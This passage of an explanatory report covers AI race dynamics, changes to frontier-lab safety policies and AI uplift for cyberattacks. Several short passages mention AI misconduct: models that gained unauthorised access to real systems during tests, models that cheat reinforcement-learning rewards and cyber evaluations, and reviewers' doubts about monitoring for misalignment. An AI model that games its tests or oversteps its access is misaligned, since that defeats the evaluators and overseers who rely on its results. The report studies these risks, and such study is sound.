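| All labs race but must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 | 54% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

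If only one of three competing labs restrains itself, it achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if all three were bound by it. The other two still create most of the danger and compete with each other for the prize, so they slow down only a little. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Audits don't reduce the commercial reward for finishing a month earlier. Gan models their possible effect as an increase in the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety, from 5% to 25%. Because safer models make rushing less dangerous, the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research and finish about two months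 sooner. The chance of catastrophe still falls by 21 percentage points, so audits are worth having in this model. But if the labs devoted the same share to safety and also followed a common rule, the chance would be only 4%.

This conclusion about audits depends partly on how Gan set up the game. Each lab picks one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival or punish one that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on labs responding to each other in these ways. In their model, an audit that showed each company what the others were building internally might help to sustain pacing, though the accord does not require anyone to publish audit results.

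Gan finds that the labs would also slow to the common-rule pace if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others, so each would face all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. The calculation also excludes foreign rivals and malicious users, who could read the findings too.

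These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the three companies are judgements from the AI Futures Project. Gan fitted *κ* to an assumed research share of 50%, so the finding that the prize drives most of the race follows partly from that assumption. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab would accept a month's delay for 1.7% instead of 8.3%, and the common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize would explain 44% of the extra risk instead of 65%, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

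Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff. Below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce its starting point, because the labs would race faster than assumed even with no prize. The claim that labs would move more slowly under a common rule than in a race is much more reliable than any specific figure in months.

### The suicide region

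Fear of a shared disaster restrains a developer only if its own caution makes the disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies two states whose caution does not have this effect. Either can deploy AGI at some cost. If the system works, the first state to deploy takes the whole prize. If it fails, the disaster hurts both states equally, whichever caused it.

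Suppose, hypothetically, that deployment costs 10 and that the system works half the time and otherwise causes a disaster that does 100 in damage to each state. If a working system is worth 60, a state that deploys first can expect 30 from the system, minus 50 for the disaster and 10 for deployment, which makes −30. A state that lets its rival deploy can expect −50, so deploying first is the smaller loss. With the other numbers fixed, deploying first beats coming second whenever a working system is worth more than 20, but it produces an expected gain only above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region".

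If the loss from the disaster is 200 instead of 100, the upper limit of the region rises to 220 and the lower limit stays at 20. The loss falls equally on the state that deploys and the state that waits, so it cancels out when the two are compared. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first.

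Rivals are less likely to slow down if each state thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose a state gives its own system a 50% chance of working and its rival's 40%, and counts a disaster as a loss of 100. It prefers to deploy first even if the prize is worth almost nothing, because it believes it is reducing the danger to everybody. Greater fear of a disaster therefore leads it to deploy sooner.

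The comparison's weakness is that it leaves out the option of neither state deploying, which would give both zero, a better result than −30. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if one's own state does not. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a different result by letting the states choose before the race begins. In that study, mutual restraint is stable once the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Both outcomes are possible in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. The suicide region describes states that are already convinced their rival will go ahead, but it doesn't show why they must be convinced.

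The same objection applies to Tan's prediction that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would not slow the race. In the model, such an event only raises the estimated harm from a catastrophe, and that estimate cancels out. In practice, it might also change what each government expects the other to do.

Tan instead proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example above, that share would have to be about 45% to keep the states from deploying before it was jointly worthwhile. The second is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much against global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

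### People and language models in the same race

All these models assume that players work out how their rival will respond, and laboratory races can test whether people do. In *To regulate or not* (2019), players who skip safety precautions save money and develop faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Fernández Domingos and Han built their experiment on that idea. They varied how severely unsafe development could hurt the player who chose it, which makes the experiment relevant to voluntary restraint.

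The player who got further won 100 points, and tied players split them. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points each round, with more for unsafe choices. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. A player who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned.

Two players who always chose safe development could each expect 59 points from a game of average length. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At 60%, a player could still gain by starting unsafely and then copying the rival. At 90%, the best strategy was to start safely and then copy the rival. A simplified model in which players imitate successful strategies predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

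People's behavior didn't show the collapse that the model predicts between 60% and 90%. The 60% and 90% groups both chose unsafe development less often than the 10% group, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the designers added the 10% group months later, after seeing the first results, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The evidence that players copied their rivals was much clearer. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This somewhat supports the idea that restraint and recklessness can both sustain themselves. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than its p-values alone suggest, because players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development only if their own last choice had been safe. If it had been unsafe, players who were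 ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. All the factors together explained very little of the variation in players' choices.

The participants were recruited online, and 44% of them were from South Africa. Their setbacks were private, so the experiment did not test whether people would show restraint when facing a shared disaster.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same two-player race and compared 60 records from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the average shares of unsafe choices were:

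| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but similar averages can hide different patterns of play. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its choices depended far more on the risk than people's did.

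Instructions also had a very large effect. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk had hardly predicted how they played.

It is not clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. That model was not among the seven in the comparison, so the result is more a reason for caution about the method than evidence about those seven. Researchers cannot safely use language models as stand-ins to study how company executives or officials would act in a race.

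Two of the models also played races with three, four and five competitors. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of competitors, although the simplest theories of racing predict that it would. The payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of competitors, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

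## Has competition reduced safety work in practice?

Theory and laboratory games can explain why a developer might neglect safety, but finding out whether any has done so requires looking at how the companies have behaved. The best evidence would come from four kinds of records.

| Record | What a reduction would look like | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing before release | Fewer days per model, without a quicker way to do the same tests | Company staff, and outside testers while they have access |
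| Staff and computing power for safety | A smaller share of the company's total | Company staff |
| Tests promised and done | A company skips a test or drops it from its policy | Anyone can read the policy, but few can check the tests |
| Safety reports | A model comes out before its report, or without one | Anyone |

Most of what the public knows about the first two comes from leaks or from outside evaluators given access by a company. Even complete records would not establish whether competition was the cause. A company may test a model for fewer days because a rival is about to release one, or because it has automated its tests, changed its managers or outgrown its procedures. A company can also do more safety work every year while its precautions fall further behind the dangers of its models.

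### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people, and testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

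Eight sources are a good number for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous, and each may have seen only part of the process. The comparison also relies on a single early model, GPT-4. A company that tests thirty models for a week each does more testing in a year than one that tests a single model for six months, but a week is too short to find a danger that takes testers two months to notice.

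Better tests could explain some of the change. In a policy update that month, OpenAI described evaluations that it can run at scale, with further checks that they measure the right things. The Decoder describes these as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but it would not explain why testers had fewer resources and did less thorough work, as the eight sources reported. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from journalists rather than from OpenAI.

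### A clause about rivals

The same update revised OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy in which the company explains how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI now reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

- confirm that the risks in the world really have changed
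- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

The third condition is weaker than it looks, because a second dangerous model adds less danger when criminals can already use the first. The fourth condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that level depends on the least careful developer. Suppose every company scores 8 out of 10 for its safeguards, until one releases a high-risk model with a score of 4. Any company with a clause like OpenAI's could then drop to 5 and still be more protective than that company.

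The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but does not show that it has done so. It is still unusually direct evidence that a frontier company expects competition to affect its safeguards. Publicly acknowledging a reduction would also help rivals and regulators notice a change they might otherwise miss.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This change is harder to blame on rivals, because dropping a risk category saves work whatever other companies do.

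### A late report at Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short document on a model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. In 2023, it and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish such reports for significant new models. Google said the first release was experimental. That is a weak excuse for a model the public could already use, but the delay was in publishing safety work, and Google said it had done the tests. The hurry to release a strong model may have caused the delay, but so may a slow approval process, which a company without rivals could also have.

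### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

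Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer works this way. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from a stricter set of measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

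- **Tests were inconclusive.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade others to act. Instead, policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
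- **One company could not meet the highest requirements alone.** Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation on protecting a model's parameters from theft. RAND considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Only the second reason is directly about competition, and it mostly concerns competition between countries. Bad tests and impossible security standards would also trouble a company with no rivals, but it could pause until the tests and its security improved, and lose only time. If Anthropic paused, it would lose customers and influence to companies that kept going, without making the world much safer. Competition therefore helps to explain why Anthropic changed the promise instead of preparing to keep it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has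 an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July.

Anthropic says its old Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build classifiers, programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This account deserves some suspicion because Anthropic benefits from it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. That goes too far given the work on classifiers, but the critics have a stronger case about the promise to pause, because a company that can rewrite such a promise as the threshold approaches is not bound very tightly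 by it.

### Pressure from a military customer

A government can also pressure a developer to relax its limits by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

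In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this account from the later court opinion.

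The meeting took place on the day Anthropic's revised safety policy took effect. The policy covers catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models, while the contract dispute was about what a customer could do with them. Anthropic did not give way in the dispute, though the shared date has encouraged people to treat the two events as one retreat.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.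 By then, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) had reported that the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems.

The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

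The dispute fits the theory of racing in one respect. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a competitor was ready to supply the department instead. Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (2026) notes that OpenAI made a deal with the department hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The timing does not show that OpenAI accepted weaker limits, but the department would have had much less power over Anthropic if it had no other supplier.

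In other respects, this case is a poor example of competition reducing safety work. Anthropic kept its limits, so the pressure penalized caution but did not end it. Only one of the two limits was mainly about safety. The company argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it objected to mass surveillance as a violation of rights. The government's stated worry was that its own software might not work in an operation, not that it would fall behind a rival in AI.

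### What reviewers could see

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, which predates the disputes of 2026, no company received an overall grade above C+. The grades measure companies against the graders' standard, so a low grade does not show that a company used to do better.

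Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

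If limited capability keeps the risk low, each more capable model reduces the safety margin, even at a company that never cuts its safety budget. This finding is more troubling than a late report, but it comes from a fairly light review, which Jurkovic and colleagues based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

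In November METR turned to the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company had updated since its previous risk report. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is changing a threshold because it was badly defined or because its models are about to cross it.

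Competition also limits what reviewers can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing such information might speed up the race. But the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's word, including rivals who might slow down if they could see that Anthropic had.

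### What employees fear

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills about models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

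Part of the worry is about reinforcement learning, which improves models quickly by having them learn through trial and error to earn rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they also get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. A company in a hurry has a strong reason to keep using the method before anyone knows how to prevent such cheating.

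Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought the executives were out of touch with the danger. These interviews are evidence of what some well-informed people expect, but they don't document any skipped tests. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist, so we can't infer what most employees think from two dozen of them.

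The report can equally support the opposite conclusion, because the companies have not released these models. But holding a model back protects the public only partly if staff and other AI systems use it inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### Signs of more caution

Some companies have accepted setbacks or scrutiny that the simplest theories of racing would not predict. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence than stated principles, which any company can announce. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, though their effect is not yet known. Anthropic also loses customers by restricting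 its Mythos models to approved organisations.

Outside scrutiny has grown too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside frontier companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the company cannot veto publication of their analysis, although it can remove confidential information.

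Accidents prompted some of the changes. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside contractor's test environment had been set up incorrectly. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and describes a month of repairs. Such repairs show that a company is learning, but also that its earlier precautions were not good enough for the models it was testing.

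Chinese developers have moved in the same direction from a lower starting point. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column about China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. More recently:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with independent tests for the most serious risks.
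- DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its parameters in stages.

A few releases in a few weeks are not enough to establish a trend, and a company can publish a report even if its tests were poor. Thorbecke credits pressure from Chinese officials, who are planning legislation, and the debate abroad about the dangers of AI, neither of which requires the companies to compete less.

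### Competition, growth or leadership?

Competition alone does not determine how much companies spend on safety. Companies in the same market have behaved differently, so their leaders evidently have some freedom to decide what to give up. Anthropic turned down terms that might have kept a major customer, while Google was late with a report it had promised. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's 2023 policy within months of its release, which Anthropic sees as an example of rivalry raising standards.

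The effects of growth are harder to separate from those of competition. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and in August OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Investors want revenue soon, even from a company without competitors, and a company that releases many more models needs more testers to maintain its old standard. Shorter testing at OpenAI could therefore have resulted from growth as much as from competition. Separating the two would require records that compare testing times when a rival's release was near with testing times when none was.

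Competition is the most convincing explanation where a company's choice would make little sense without rivals. Without them, OpenAI would have no use for a clause about other developers' safeguards, and Anthropic would have given up much less by keeping its promise to pause. Both changes concern promises about future models. The evidence that competition has already reduced testing itself comes mostly from anonymous accounts of one company in early 2025.

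There is better evidence that safety work has grown more slowly than the need for it. Companies now publish more about their risks and give more outsiders access than they did in 2023, yet METR's reviewers are still reassured mainly by the limits of what the models can do. Competition can widen that gap by bringing the next model sooner, even if no staff or computing power is taken away from safety.

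## How much does AI help with cyberattacks?

The limits of what AI models can do in computer security are becoming less reassuring. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network, and both took control of it. AISI had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

AI's contribution to cyberattacks is measured by uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. A model that can break into a network may not make criminals more dangerous, because many of them could already break in. But AI can let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to need a specialist. It can also let skilled people work faster, so that the same team attacks more organisations. Finally, it can find zero-days, which are flaws that even the software's maker didn't know about. Because zero-days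 have no fix yet, they expose even organisations that install every update.

### Tests on simulated networks

The first AISI cyberattack test that a model completed was The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

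OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't easily avoid them by not training models to hack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones more often and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

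Both networks contained a route that the designers had planted for the model to find. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has no planted route and much stronger protection. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models' only instruction was to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

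| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

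GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had not previously seen models on its cyber ranges form hypotheses about a system, run experiments to test them and build their own tools.

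Twelve successes in a row are good evidence about this particular network. If the true success rate were below about 78%, such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time. But repeated runs on one network say little about how a model would do on a different one, and the test conditions differed from a real attack in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

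- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to its alarms.
- A mistake in setting up the router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The designers had turned off a group of Windows security features that worked badly in the simulation.
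- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

Active defenders can make attacks much harder. In an exercise by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, one organisation's security team took less than 20 minutes to isolate all three computers that CISA's testers had broken into, which forced the testers to abandon their original route, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. When the exercise resumed on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, the testers still found ways to privileged systems. Zero Energy therefore probably overstates how easily the models would beat a company with an alert security team, though such a team would not make the company safe.

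The simulation was also harder than reality in some respects, because it had no careless employees and none of the forgotten old equipment that makes many real networks easy to enter. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be an easier or harder target.

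A more basic problem is that models sometimes cheat in tests. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. Testers therefore also have to check how a model succeeded.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model gets that rating if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. The results mostly concern the second condition, since the models had only a goal and had to work out the rest.

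AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Later models exceeded that trend.

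None of these tests measures uplift directly, because AISI did not compare people working with and without the models. Still, someone with access to GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would not need to know how to do what the model did on its own. They would need a way to reach the target's network and a few hundred dollars. On this evidence, the potential uplift for an unskilled attacker is large, and safeguards and access restrictions do much to limit it.

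### Can models find new flaws?

Tests on simulated networks can overstate a model's ability if the designers planted the weaknesses. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, found that every model it tested did almost perfectly against a planted flaw. But all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large, widely used piece of software. One analysed the right component correctly and still missed the flaw, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

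Other tests had more success on real software. During an OpenAI test that used recently disclosed flaws, Astra found two zero-days on its own, as SecurityWeek reported. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and it measured a sharp improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
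|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did about equally well on easy, medium and hard tasks, so those labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for models. The zeros in the last row are more informative because they suggest that some real systems were still beyond both models.

Booz Allen's result and Astra's two zero-days are compatible. Finding one particular flaw is much harder than finding any flaw, and an attacker who isn't set on one target can search many programs and use whatever turns up. Asking a model to find a single hidden flaw is therefore a severe test that can understate the danger. Counting the flaws a model finds anywhere can overstate it, since a model that finds two may be no use against the system an attacker wants to enter.

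### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation.

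Taken literally, those percentages mean that the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. A state-backed group could probably also have attacked the same targets without AI by using more people or taking longer, so the campaign is evidence that AI speeds up attacks, not that it makes new ones possible.

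Critics doubted that AI had run as much of the campaign as Anthropic estimated. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other security teams normally use to look for the same attackers, so outsiders could not check the estimate. The company also stood to benefit from the story, which advertised the power of its model and the quality of its monitoring. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) nevertheless treats the campaign as the point at which AI began to act as the attacker. It adds that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen also stands to benefit when clients take the threat seriously, because it sells cyber defence.

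Criminals have had similar help. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described one who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it. Another sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a copy. This seller seemed unable to write the difficult parts without AI, so the case is unusually clear evidence that AI can make an unskilled person more capable.

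A company that runs a model can read what its users asked and what the model did, which victims and police usually cannot. Its reports are therefore the best evidence of how much of an attack AI carried out. But the reports cover only the users the company caught on its own service. The company may never learn how much damage those users did, and it cannot see anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

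On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One of these hacking tools was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. But the NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

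NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their aims. This can still do a lot of harm. An organisation with an old, unfixed weakness may have avoided attack so far only because no human attacker had time to look for it.

Only three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the flaws that AI has recently uncovered. Some may also be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks overall.

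### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

An AI system that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. Defenders have some advantages. A software company can scan its own source code before anyone else sees the product. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems. Developers can also give defenders better tools than the public gets. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Until then, many defenders had found that frontier models often refused to help them, so safeguards against attackers were also hampering defence.

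Defenders have been using these tools heavily. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in his speech for its annual report in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month.

A software fix protects only the computers where it has been installed. A hospital or factory may have to test the fix and then find a time to shut down its systems before installing it. Attackers don't need to be as careful, because they lose very little if an attack crashes the victim's computer. They also learn from a published fix that anyone who hasn't installed it has a weakness.

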